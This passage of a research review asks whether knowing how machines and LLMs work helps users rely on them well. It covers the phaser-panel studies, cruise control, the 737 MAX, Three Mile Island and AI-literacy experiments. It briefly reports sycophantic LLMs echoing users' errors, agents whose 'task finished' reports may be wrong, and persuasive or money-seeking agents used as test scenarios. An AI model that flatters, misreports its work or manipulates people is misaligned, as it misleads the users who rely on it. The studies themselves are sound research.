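Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) questions whether there is a "black box problem" at all. Krishnan argues that words such as "interpretable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so it is difficult to say when an algorithm is interpretable enough. People also often want interpretability for the sake of another goal, such as avoiding discrimination, which they may be able to achieve in other ways. For example, a bank can compare its model's decisions about men and women with similar finances without interpreting the model. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* similarly argues that opacity in medicine is a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a model works beyond its original setting or that clinicians use it well.

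Krishnan's argument seems right where people know what they are worried about and can test for it. It is weaker for problems that nobody has thought of, where understanding can help most. But it does mean that people who want users to know more about LLMs should be able to say which decisions that knowledge would improve.

### "It only predicts the next word"

People can also understand a mechanism correctly and draw the wrong conclusion from it. An LLM does produce its answers one token at a time, and some people concluded from this that it could only recombine phrases from its training data. In a well-known description from 2021, quoted in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, a language model is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms". Anyone who thought this description was complete should have expected LLMs to contribute nothing new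 to mathematics. The results OpenAI released in October 2026 show that this expectation was wrong.

The inference fails because next-token prediction describes how the output appears and says little about the computation behind it. The probability of any text w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, whoever or whatever writes it, is a product of next-token probabilities:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

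A system that matched a good mathematician's probabilities for every next word would write proofs just as good, and it would still be predicting the next word. This doesn't show that training can produce such a system, but it does show that a system can't be ruled incapable of good proofs just because it "only predicts the next word".

Woodward's test leads to the same conclusion. GPT-2, an early LLM that could barely stay on topic, also produced text one token at a time. Since weak and strong models have this in common, it can't explain why one fails at a proof and another succeeds, just as birth control pills can't explain why a man doesn't get pregnant.

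In a 2022 paper, Shanahan wrote that next-token prediction is enough to solve some reasoning problems that were not in the training data, which would be impossible if an LLM only cut and pasted text. Shanahan thought larger models might come to match a theorem prover but doubted that people could trust them, because nothing guaranteed that their steps followed the rules of logic. Proof checkers now provide that guarantee for some mathematics.

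But Shanahan also wrote that the mechanisms inside a bare LLM cannot be sensitive to whether its words are true. This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Chen, Quan and colleagues that a model's internal states can help distinguish correct citation details from false ones. Those states may only reflect how well the model has memorised a reference, but even that would help indicate whether the reference is right.

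The structural knowledge that survives this objection is knowledge of what an answer depends on, such as the weights, the text of the conversation and any tools that add to that text. It helps a user predict what will change if they turn on search or start a new conversation. It leaves out almost everything about the individual weights, but on Woodward's account a coarse explanation can still be a real one. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, questions whether early versions of that account can show that a coarse explanation is ever better than a detailed one. Users don't need to settle this, because nobody can yet give them a detailed explanation.

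Complete mechanistic understanding might reveal how hard a problem a model can solve, but for now people have to find out by testing, and the results go out of date. Someone who learned a few years ago that chatbots often get long multiplications wrong may now be rejecting correct answers.

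## What do older machines show about how much an operator must know?

If understanding helps mainly when something changes or breaks, it should also have helped people operating older machines. Psychologists have compared people who know how a device works with people who know only the steps for using it, and accident investigators have documented what operators knew when a machine failed.

### A control panel from Star Trek

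For *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (1983), Kieras and Bovair taught 40 people to use a panel with a power switch, a three-way selector, two buttons and four lights. The goal was to make one of the lights flash. Half learned the steps by rote. The others first learned that the panel fired the phasers (energy weapons) of the starship Enterprise, and studied a diagram of the parts behind it. Power flowed from the ship to a booster, then to two accumulators that stored it, and from one of these to the phasers. The selector set which accumulator supplied the power, and each accumulator had its own firing button.

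Both groups then received the same training in ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. They took one test right after the training, another in which they were asked to look for shortcuts, and a third about a week later.

| | Learned the mechanism | Learned by rote |
|---|---|---|
| Average training time per procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct straight after training | 82% | 70% |
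| Correct a week later | 78% | 71% |
| Used a shortcut a week later, when one existed | 48% | 16% |
| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 16.8 seconds | 20.1 seconds |

The lesson on the mechanism took 1,141 seconds on average and saved about 760 seconds of later training, so someone who only wanted to learn the ten procedures would have finished about six minutes sooner by rote. The lesson's advantage in accuracy had also shrunk after a week.

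The largest difference was in shortcuts. Kieras and Bovair had deliberately put unnecessary steps into four of the procedures. For example, they taught people to turn on the power, set the selector and press the firing button before reporting a broken booster. But the booster has its own light, so someone who knows that all the power passes through the booster can report the fault as soon as that light fails to come on.

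Knowing the mechanism also led to some mistakes. The group that had learned it was more likely to press no firing button at all, having wrongly concluded that the device could not work. Both groups also did badly when the phasers were broken. The main accumulator's light was on, so the fault had to lie further along, but most people tried the other accumulator anyway. People can have the knowledge they need to work something out and still not use it. A week later, only 11% of those who knew the mechanism handled this case correctly, compared with 21% of the rote learners.

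In a second experiment, ten people had to find the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. The five who knew the mechanism needed an average of 7.4 actions to find a procedure that takes at least seven. Four of the other five began with a shorter procedure, which takes five actions, but needed an average of 26 to find it. Some of them suspected the experimenters of tricking them, and one wanted to throw the machine out of the window. The group that didn't know the mechanism caught up with practice. On their first run through the malfunctions, they tried 23.1 actions per situation, compared with 9.2 for the group that knew it. By their third run, they tried 8.2.

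### What each switch is connected to

The lesson had included a story, some general principles and a diagram of the connections. Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model for a Simple Device*, gave 30 people different versions to find out which information mattered. Those who learned how the controls related to the internal parts needed an average of 6.3 actions to deal with a situation, compared with 21.0 for those who did not. For those who learned this, it made no difference whether the parts came with a Star Trek story or had dull names such as "buffer" and "pulser".

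Of the ten people without this information, five had read a lesson of similar length on the imaginary physics of phasers, with its own diagram and quiz. They averaged 17.7 actions, compared with 24.3 for the other five, who had learned nothing about the inside. The difference was not statistically significant, but with groups this small, a modest benefit is still possible.

An operator who knows that the switch lets power in, the selector connects an accumulator and the button releases its charge can work backwards from the goal of powering the phasers to the steps required. Learning how antimatter reacts with ordinary matter would teach the operator something about the power, but not which button to press. Even the useful principle that power flows along a path helps only someone who also knows where the controls are on that path.

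Kieras and Bovair concluded that even quite superficial knowledge of a mechanism can be useful if people can work out from it what to do. They expected such knowledge to help with new devices, new goals, malfunctions, inefficient procedures and half-forgotten steps. They also thought that a model of a very complex system might be so complex that learning it would bring no advantage. Telephone users, for instance, gain nothing from knowing about the switching network.

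A later study seems to contradict their results. Staderman (2003), in *Communicating expertise in system operation and fault diagnosis to non-experts*, put a similar panel on a computer screen and gave 50 students one of five displays. Students who saw only the device took 25.6 seconds per operation and chose 2.55 wrong procedures. Those who also saw a diagram of the inside took 34.2 seconds and chose 3.28. (The statistical tests treated every operation as a separate observation although each group had only ten people, so they overstate how certain these differences are.)

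But Staderman displayed the diagram without teaching it thoroughly or checking that students had learned it. The students also all had a list of seven procedures, one of which always worked, so they could try each in turn. Many ignored the diagram or had trouble relating it to the device, whose controls already ran sensibly from left to right. The study is good evidence that an explanation on the screen can interfere with an easy task. It is weaker evidence about people who have learned the explanation, and no evidence about what they remember a week later.

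### Drivers whose car does not see the motorcycle

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed and slows it down behind a slower vehicle. It can miss motorcycles and stationary objects, so the driver has to notice when it isn't reacting.

*The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety and Performance* (Gaspar, Carney and colleagues, 2020) compared 39 drivers who understood a car's cruise control well with 39 who did not. The researchers chose the drivers with a short quiz and widened the gap by giving the stronger group fuller training. On a later test of the system's limitations, the stronger group averaged 92% and the weaker group 47%. All the drivers then spent about 40 minutes in a simulator, where the cruise control failed to detect a slow motorcycle, a work zone and a car at the edge of the lane.

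Among drivers who switched the system off in these situations, those in the stronger group tended to do so sooner and kept a greater distance from the hazard. The stronger group had three collisions and the weaker group had five, which is too few to show a difference. Test scores correlated with the time drivers took to switch the system off at −0.31 to −0.36, so they accounted for only 10% to 13% of the variation. The researchers didn't assign drivers to the groups at random. Eighteen drivers in the stronger group had driven a car with adaptive cruise control before, compared with three in the weaker group, and that experience may explain part of the result.

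The fuller training mostly covered what the system could and couldn't do, and occasionally explained why, for example that the radar detects only what is directly ahead. It therefore supports teaching people about the system's limitations more than teaching them how the radar works.

Drivers don't reliably learn these limitations from experience. *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (Carney, Gaspar and colleagues, 2022) followed 37 people for six months after they bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. Their average score for understanding the system rose from 68.6% to 74.9%, an increase that could be due to chance, while their confidence rose from 70.6% to 84.1%. Twelve ended up with low scores and high confidence. Yet *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2026) reports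 that most drivers neither seek nor receive formal instruction.

When 27 of the new owners drove in the simulator, their test scores didn't predict how quickly they reacted. Scores did predict reaction speed once Carney and colleagues added the drivers from the earlier study. The small sample may explain the difference, but the combined analysis also has the same weakness as the earlier study, whose groups differed in experience.

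A list of limitations may not be the best thing to teach, either. DeGuzman (2023) points out that advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS) may have too many for drivers to learn and remember. The alternative is to teach drivers that they remain responsible for watching the road, whatever the system is doing. DeGuzman and Donmez (2022), in *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations*, found that the two kinds of training led to similar knowledge and similar intentions to rely on the system. In a simulator study, *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system*, DeGuzman and colleagues (2024) found that drivers taught about their responsibility made fewer long glances away from the road when there were no signs of trouble ahead. Drivers taught about limitations took over more slowly than drivers with no training.

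A rule that applies everywhere did better than a list of exceptions. But watching the road is useful because a driver can see a motorcycle without knowing whether the car has detected it.

### What pilots did not know about the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX shows the risk of relying on operators to follow a procedure while telling them nothing about the mechanism that might make it necessary. When a sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high relative to the airflow, a new automatic function called MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS used only one sensor at a time, so a faulty sensor could trigger it.

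Boeing did not explain MCAS in the manual for flight crews. Pilots already had a procedure for a "runaway stabiliser", which included switching off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. Boeing assumed that if MCAS malfunctioned, pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and respond correctly, whatever its cause.

The US National Transportation Safety Board examined this assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the stabiliser movement in a simulator, but without the sensor failure that would cause it. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor also made the control column shake and set off warnings about speed and altitude. The movement also didn't quite match the checklist, which described a stabiliser that moved continuously, whereas MCAS stopped when the pilot used the trim switches on the control column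 and could start again five seconds later.

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew who knew nothing of MCAS encountered this fault, switched off the motor and reached their destination. The next day, another crew on the same aircraft countered MCAS more than 20 times but never switched off the motor, and all 189 people on board died. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded in its 2019 final report that the lack of guidance on MCAS had made it harder for crews to respond properly.

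After the crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration told pilots to use the runaway stabiliser procedure if this happened, and Boeing sent airlines a description of MCAS. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew switched off the motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser enough by hand. The electric trim later came back into use, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died. Investigators disagreed about how far the crew's actions contributed. The US board argued that the flight would have been saved if the crew had followed existing procedures correctly, including controlling the aircraft's speed.

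The case is strong evidence against hiding an automatic function that can work against the operator. The pilots did not know that the system would start again after they used the trim switches. Knowledge of this kind, which links an operator's action to what the system does next, helped in Kieras's experiment. But knowing more might not have been enough in so little time. Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once each time the nose rose too high. Pilots also had to train for the failure in a simulator.

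### Nuclear operators who need not name the accident

The nuclear industry drew almost the opposite lesson from its own accident. In March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control-room light suggested that the valve was closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Other instruments led the operators to think there was too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. About half of the reactor core melted.

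Emergency procedures at the time were mostly organised by event. Operators first had to decide what kind of accident they were facing, such as a broken pipe or a loss of power, and then follow the procedure for it. If they got the diagnosis wrong, they could follow every step correctly and still be using the wrong procedure.

After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to revise these procedures. Its *Guidelines for the Preparation of Emergency Operating Procedures* (1982) called for instructions that would let operators keep the plant safe without first identifying what had gone wrong. Operators check whether the chain reaction has stopped, whether the core has enough cooling and whether the containment building is intact, and they restore whichever of these functions is failing. If the readings show that the cooling water is too close to boiling, for example,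 they add water whether the cause is a stuck valve or a cracked pipe.

The emergency procedures that US nuclear plants adopted after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident are probably the best precedent for rules that operators can follow without first diagnosing the fault. No commercial reactor in the United States has had a core meltdown since the accident, but training and control rooms also improved, so the procedures can't be the only reason.

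Operators who have written procedures still need to think. In *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) watched crews deal with simulated accidents that the procedures did not fully fit. The crews had to work out what was happening and whether the prescribed steps made sense. The engineers who wrote the procedures also had to understand the plant thoroughly. They worked out in advance which functions mattered and which readings would reveal trouble, so that operators didn't have to do so during an emergency.

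### Wrong pictures that lead to safe habits

Home computer users have no control-room training, and their ideas about how computers work are often wrong. For *Folk Models of Home Computer Security*, Wash (2010) interviewed 33 home users in the United States and found eight common ways of thinking about viruses and hackers. Some thought of hackers as burglars looking for financial information. Others thought hackers targeted only "big fish", such as rich people or large companies.

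Neither picture describes a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that criminals can use to send spam or attack websites. A botnet's owner may want a computer just for its internet connection, however little money its user has. But the burglar picture still gives people a reason to protect their computers, while under the "big fish" picture most people have no reason to bother. Safety depends on which precautions a picture makes seem worthwhile, so even an inaccurate picture can help people stay safe.

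Similarly, a chatbot user who imagines a well-read but careless assistant misunderstands how the system works but still has a good reason to check its references. However, Wash studied how people explained their decisions and did not measure whose computers stayed safe. A mental picture that encourages one good habit may not protect the user from a new threat.

### What carries over to language models

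An LLM is much harder to reason about than the phaser panel, which had so few parts that people could learn all the relevant connections in 19 minutes. A request can be worded in far more ways than a three-setting switch can be set, and no diagram lets a user work out from the weights whether an answer will be right. But the software around the model has a few controls, such as search and an agent's permissions. Kieras's results suggest that users could benefit from learning what those controls change, even if they learn nothing about neural networks.

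Operators of cars and power stations can usually see that something is wrong, which weakens the comparison with AI. A driver can see a motorcycle that the car has failed to detect, for example, but a user may not notice a false sentence in a summary because it looks like the true ones around it. Rismani and colleagues note that the failures of AI writing assistants can be subtle and often do not cause serious harm immediately. Developers also tend to make these assistants as effortless as possible to use, which gives users little reason to stop and check.

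Rules based on symptoms work only if people can observe the symptoms. "Look up every reference" works without a diagnosis because the lookup provides evidence independent of the model. An agent's report that it has finished a task may be no more reliable than the valve light at Three Mile Island, so the user needs to check the file or bank balance directly.

Updates also weaken the comparison. Engineers could spend years on emergency procedures for a nuclear plant because the plant would run for decades and they knew which functions had to continue. The 737 MAX shows that a single new function can undermine what experienced operators know about a familiar machine. Developers change LLM products far more often than Boeing changes the 737, and few chatbot users get a bulletin about the changes, let alone simulator practice.

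## Does teaching people how language models work make them use them more safely?

Operators of older machines did better when they knew what their controls were connected to. Experiments on whether something similar holds for LLM users are recent and mostly small. Ideally, a researcher would teach a randomly chosen group how LLMs work, give another group an equally long lesson on something else, and then measure over-reliance and under-reliance in both. Each existing experiment departs from this design in some way, and several measure something other than behaviour.

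People can learn a good deal about LLMs and still use them exactly as before. A lesson can also change what people think an LLM is or how confident they feel, and either change could make them more or less careful.

### What people learn from the lessons

In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, Pope and Tedre (2026) had first-year computing students at a Finnish university train a tiny language model in a web browser for homework. The students chose the training text, such as children's stories or Shakespeare, and watched the model's output change from random characters to increasingly coherent text. Before and after the exercise, 162 of them explained why language models sometimes produce wrong or strange text. The share who blamed the training data rose from 13% to 38%. Mentions of two mistaken explanations, that the model had searched the web badly or had mistranslated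 from English into Finnish, fell from 37 to 10.

The students had no comparison group, and an exercise in choosing training data makes "the training data" an obvious answer. Their new explanations also may not apply well to commercial chatbots. Students often wrote that the data set was too small or the training too short, which is true of a model trained for a few minutes on Shakespeare but poorly explains why a chatbot trained on an enormous amount of text invents a reference. "It searched the web badly" is wrong about an LLM without a search tool but can be right about an assistant that has one. A student could therefore move towards the textbook answer and become slightly worse at diagnosing errors in the chatbot they use.

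What people learn from looking inside a larger model is less clear. Lincroft and colleagues compared two interactive tools with 61 non-experts. PatchLens displays a model's intermediate states as words and lets learners alter them, while Transformer Explainer is an animated diagram of GPT-2. A knowledge test afterwards was inconclusive, but PatchLens users explored more (21 of 32 wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of 29) and found the work less mentally demanding. Because both groups studied the inside of a model, even a clear test result would not have shown whether either lesson was better than none.

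Before building PatchLens, the researchers watched thirteen philosophy graduate students use a similar technique. One student gave a model the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and found that several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly. This hints at a gender stereotype, but the student was unsure how to draw a firm conclusion from it about the model in general, and a chatbot user would have the same difficulty.

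Lincroft and colleagues also describe an earlier comparison of interactive tutorials with static ones and with no tutorial. The interactive tutorials improved people's understanding of fairness, diversity and data representation. On the fourth topic, LLMs, scores fell in every group, including the one with no tutorial. The fall in that group suggests a problem with the test, so the result is weak evidence that the tutorials did harm, but it doesn't show that they helped either.

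### Beliefs about minds, and confidence

Shanahan argued that people who remember how LLMs work are less likely to mistake them for people. Chen and colleagues tested part of this claim in their first experiment. They recruited 470 American adults with little knowledge of AI. Each participant watched either no video or one of three the researchers had made, which presented LLMs as machines, tools or companions. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought LLMs had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired.

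The companion video raised the average rating of LLMs' mental capacities to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. The machine video, which explained next-word prediction, made no detectable difference compared with no video. Ratings may have had little room to fall, because people outside the companion group already rated LLMs' emotional capacities at only 1.62. Someone who has spent months confiding in a chatbot might respond differently to the same explanation.

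Using an LLM's answers also had some effect on how people rated its mental capacities. In a second experiment, some participants gave their ratings before answering factual questions with the help of the LLM's often faulty responses, and others gave them afterward. Among those who had seen the companion video, the rating for cognitive capacities was 5.83 before the task and 5.41 after it.

People who watched the machine video were more confident than people who saw no video that they could get an LLM to do what they wanted (5.15 compared with 4.70), and they felt more positive about LLMs. The tool video also raised confidence, to 5.39, but it included advice on writing requests. Because the machine video gave no such advice, its viewers became more confident in using an LLM without learning much about how to use one. This resembles the illusion of explanatory depth, although nobody tested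 whether the confidence was misplaced.

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes and colleagues at Aalto University had people solve logic problems with ChatGPT and estimate how well they had done. People overestimated their scores, and those who already had higher AI literacy were more confident but judged their performance less accurately.

Other evidence points the opposite way. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) cites a study of clinicians choosing treatments with advice from an AI system. Those who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment in line with the advice as those who were "extremely familiar". But following advice is only over-reliance when the advice is wrong. And people who choose to learn about AI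 probably differ from other people in many other ways, so neither correlation can show what effect teaching would have.

### A writing assistant that makes mistakes

Rismani and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of knowing how the system works. They asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing tools to write a cover letter for a customer service job, using an assistant that suggested next sentences whenever the writer pressed a key. Everyone watched a video on how to use the assistant. For half of them, the video also explained that an LLM generates the suggestions, that software then filters them, and how the writer's text and instructions affect them. The researchers set the assistant to put a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

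Of the people who saw the longer video, 79% knew that the software filtered the suggestions, compared with 21% of the others. But the letters by people who saw the longer video contained more errors, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

| | Learned how it works | Learned only how to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted suggestions that contained a planted error | 22.6% | 14.6% |
| The same measure in an eight-person pilot | 11% | 22% |
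| Native English speakers | 10 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Rating for ease of use, out of 5 | 4.38 | 3.88 |

Someone who picked suggestions at random would have accepted errors 40% of the time, so both groups were screening the suggestions. The group that knew less about the system seems to have screened them better, although the difference in how often the groups accepted errors was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.084).

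The table also shows why the result is uncertain. The pilot result went in the opposite direction, and the group that learned only how to use the assistant had more native English speakers, which is an advantage in spotting language errors. The difference in accepted errors per word of the letter was significant (p = 0.015), but not after the researchers adjusted for native language (p = 0.073). Two independent raters judged both groups' letters about equally relevant, clear and well pitched.

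If the effect is real, overtrust could be one cause. Rismani and colleagues suggest that people may have taken the explanation as a sign that the system was competent. The higher rating for ease of use fits this, but the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of ratings they compared.

Another, less worrying possibility is that the people who knew how the assistant worked were checking its content rather than its spelling. That would be a sensible use of what they knew, even if it went badly here. Someone who has learned that an LLM produces likely text has good reason to expect correct spelling, because correctly spelled words are usually the likely ones. The planted mistakes came from a separate instruction to add them, which nobody could have predicted from an account of ordinary text generation.

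### Answers that contradict themselves

For their second experiment, Chen and colleagues recruited 604 people, showed them the same videos or none, and gave them eight factual questions with two possible answers each. Every question came with a written response that the researchers had prepared and attributed to a fictitious LLM called Theta. Half of the responses were wrong, and half, including some of the right ones, contradicted themselves. For example, one response first said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then said that diving there was completely banned.

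The videos made almost no difference to overall reliance. People gave the same answer as Theta 75.1% of the time after the machine video, 74.4% after the tool video, 76.6% after the companion video and 75.8% after no video. Each group had about 150 people, which makes this better evidence than most that a short explanation does not change ordinary reliance.

The one exception was that when Theta contradicted itself, people who had seen the machine video agreed with it 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all four groups. They agreed with consistent answers about as often as everyone else, so they had not simply become more suspicious in general. Because the machine video didn't warn about errors, this is the best sign so far that explaining how the system works can make people read more critically.

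The effect is small, though. Each person saw four self-contradictory answers, so a difference of five percentage points is about one extra rejection for every five people. Half of those answers were correct, so people who rejected more of them did not necessarily get more questions right. Ideally, a user who spots a contradiction looks the answer up, but participants in this experiment could only choose between two options.

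In both video experiments, people knew the subject was LLMs and had just watched a lesson about them. How long any effect lasts is unknown.

### Wrong advice on puzzles and diagnoses

Puppart and Aru tested 36 final-year students at Estonian high schools. All of them read a short introduction to ChatGPT's strengths. The text given to 19 of them also explained next-word prediction, how to write a good prompt, and ChatGPT's limitations, with screenshots of real mistakes. It ended with tips such as asking the same question several times and verifying facts. The students then saw eight maths puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT, and decided whether to use it. Four of the recommendations were wrong.

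Those who had read the longer text accepted 48.7% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 55.9% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 36.8% of the right ones, compared with 19.1%, and that difference was statistically significant. Converting these percentages into numbers of puzzles shows the overall effect:

| Average per student | Longer text | Introduction only |
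|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 4 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Right recommendations rejected, out of 4 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Appropriate decisions, out of 8 | 4.6 | 5.0 |

By this measure, the lesson made students slightly worse at deciding when to rely on ChatGPT. It reduced over-reliance a little, if at all, and roughly doubled under-reliance.

With so few students, even the direction of the effect on over-reliance is uncertain. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. The researchers also excluded five students for reading the longer text in under 30 seconds. This was reasonable, but it means the groups are no longer quite random, because careless readers of the short text could stay in.

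Students who spent longer on their decisions seem to have rejected more of the recommendations, whether those were right or wrong. The lesson did not make students take longer to decide.

Puppart and Aru mention an earlier experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text on AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. They point out that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT.

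People can still be misled by bad advice after longer training. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) asked doctors who had taken a course on AI to diagnose a set of cases with advice from an LLM. Doctors who received advice containing deliberate errors made less accurate diagnoses than those who received the unaltered advice. All of the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they did better than untrained doctors would have, though it can be misread as showing that training failed.

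LLMs tend to go along with what people tell them, so they can seem to confirm a mistake that the user made earlier in the conversation. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) examined this in conversations where people produced rankings with an AI's help. When users' errors spread into the AI's responses, both its feedback and the users' final results got worse. A lesson in AI literacy and prompting improved the advice, because the AI copied users' wrong rankings less directly, but it did not stop the errors from spreading. The prompting part seems the more likely cause of the improvement, since a lesson can change an AI's answers only by changing what people type.

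### Resisting persuasion

The most encouraging result, which concerns a different risk, comes from *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026). The paper introduces LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people play the part of an LLM during training. They first choose likely next tokens, and their error score rises when they choose badly. Then they imitate example answers, and finally they pick the better of two acceptable answers.

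The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to this tutorial or to an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each participant then dealt with one of three AI agents. The first asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children. The second tried to get money out of people by any means, for no particular cause. The third helped people book a hotel and promoted certain hotels as "Featured". Participants knew they would not lose real money, but the researchers asked them to act as if they would.

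| Share who paid or chose the promoted hotel | History video | LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| Charity appeal | 75.9% | 69.2% |
| Malicious request for money | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| Hotel booking | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| All three | 59.4% | 48.2% |

Fan and colleagues report that 68 of the 141 people who took the LLMimic tutorial (48%) were persuaded, compared with 79 of the 133 who watched the video (59%). The odds of being persuaded, meaning the number persuaded divided by the number not persuaded, were 36% lower with the tutorial, or 42% lower after adjusting for differences such as education and experience with AI. The adjusted result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045), and the true reduction in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 66%. The effect was not significant in any of the three scenarios on its own.

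Compliance fell by 6.7 percentage points for the charity appeal and 6.2 for the malicious request, so there is no sign here that the tutorial helped people tell a good cause from a bad one. It fell most for hotels, where the promoted choice might have been suitable. This resembles the problem among the Estonian students, where those who had learned to be wary turned down good advice along with bad.

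People who had done the tutorial showed some hints of better judgement. Among those who paid anything, they gave more on average to the charity than the others did ($72 compared with $63) and less to the malicious agent ($43 compared with $61). But only 11 people in each group paid the malicious agent, and it is easy to be generous with imaginary money. The tutorial group also spent longer with the hotel agent and rated it as more truthful, though fewer of them took its suggestion.

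It is unclear whether learning how LLMs are trained made the difference. The tutorial also showed people manipulative messages, had them produce persuasive ones about losing weight, and demonstrated how an LLM can use emotional appeals and personal details. A lesson on sales tactics that didn't explain how LLMs work might have worked just as well.

The participants' own reports don't settle this. The tutorial raised self-rated AI literacy from 51.4 to 55.2 out of 70, but people with higher ratings were no better at resisting. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, and people who had done the tutorial did not feel significantly more able to stop AI from influencing them. The questionnaires didn't capture whatever the tutorial changed, which is a good reason not to judge courses by how much people say they have learned.

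### Why these experiments don't settle the question

| Experiment | People | What the lesson contained | Knowledge, beliefs or confidence | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rismani and colleagues | 48 | Mechanism, added to instructions for use | Knew more about the system | More errors in letters |
| Chen and colleagues, machine video | 470 and 604, in four groups | Mechanism | More confident, with no change in beliefs about minds | Same overall reliance, less agreement with self-contradictory answers |
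| Puppart and Aru | 36 | Mechanism, limitations and tips | Felt better informed about mechanism and use | Over-reliance unclear, more under-reliance |
| Fan and colleagues | 274 | Mechanism and persuasion | Higher self-rated literacy | Less persuasion, good and bad |
| Koyuturk and colleagues | Not compared here | AI literacy and prompting | Not compared here | Better advice from the AI, but errors still spread |
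| Pope and Tedre | 162, no comparison group | Training a small model | More explanations based on training data | Not measured |
| Lincroft and colleagues | 61 | Two tools for looking inside a model | Inconclusive | Safe use not measured |

Only the first two experiments provide much evidence about the effect of explaining the mechanism by itself, and they give little support to the idea that it makes people much safer. In the others, any benefit or harm could have come from the warnings, the tips or the material on persuasion. For example, the Estonian students may have rejected good answers because they had seen screenshots of mistakes, not because they had learned about next-word prediction.

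Sample size is the other problem. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is

n ≈ 16 × (s / d)²

where n is the number of people needed in each group, s is the standard deviation of the scores and d is the difference the researcher hopes to detect. In the Estonian experiment, the standard deviation for over-reliance was about 29 percentage points. To have a good chance of detecting a fall of 10 points, which would be well worth having, the researchers would have needed about 16 × (29/10)² ≈ 135 students in each group. They had 19 and 17. The cover-letter experiment had 24 people in each group, a number the researchers chose with the help of a pilot whose result then reversed. Neither experiment can rule out a useful benefit or a serious harm.

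A more basic problem, which larger samples would not fix, is that the lessons didn't teach what the tests required. Students who knew that an LLM predicts tokens still had to solve a maths puzzle to find out which answer was wrong. Chen and colleagues chose questions that people were unlikely to know the answers to, and nobody could turn on a search tool, start a new conversation or ask for a source. By contrast, knowing the mechanism helped in Kieras's experiments with the phaser panel because people could use that knowledge to decide which control to operate.

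So these experiments mostly test whether an explanation makes people more vigilant in general. The argument for understanding was that it helps when something changes or when no rule covers the situation. Testing that requires a different experiment. Researchers could let people work with an assistant for a while, then disconnect its search tool without telling them and see who notices that the references have become less trustworthy. Or they could give people a rule about references and see who also applies it to phone numbers.

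## Do rules, warnings and explanations work better?

Lessons on how LLMs work have so far had small and uncertain effects on how people use them. This would be a stronger argument against the lessons if the alternatives worked better. Companies and schools can instead use measures that don't teach how the system works, such as warning labels, lists of questions not to ask, tips on writing requests, and explanations or links attached to each answer. Researchers have tested several of these, often with more participants than in the experiments on lessons.

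### Accepting less and choosing better

Suppose a chatbot gives someone 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and the person accepts 90% of each. A warning label might make them more cautious in general, so that they accept only 60% of each. Or they might learn to spot some of the errors, and accept 85% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones.

| | At first | After a warning | After learning to spot errors |
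|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 72 | 48 | 68 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 18 | 12 | 8 |
| Appropriate decisions, out of 100 | 74 | 56 | 80 |

After the warning, the person accepts a third fewer wrong answers but also rejects 24 more right ones, and is no better at telling the two apart. If an experiment measured only over-reliance, the warning would look like a success.

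Psychologists measure the ability to tell the two apart with a quantity called sensitivity:

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. In the example, d′ is zero before and after the warning because the two shares are equal each time. d′ is about 1.3 for the person who learned to spot errors.

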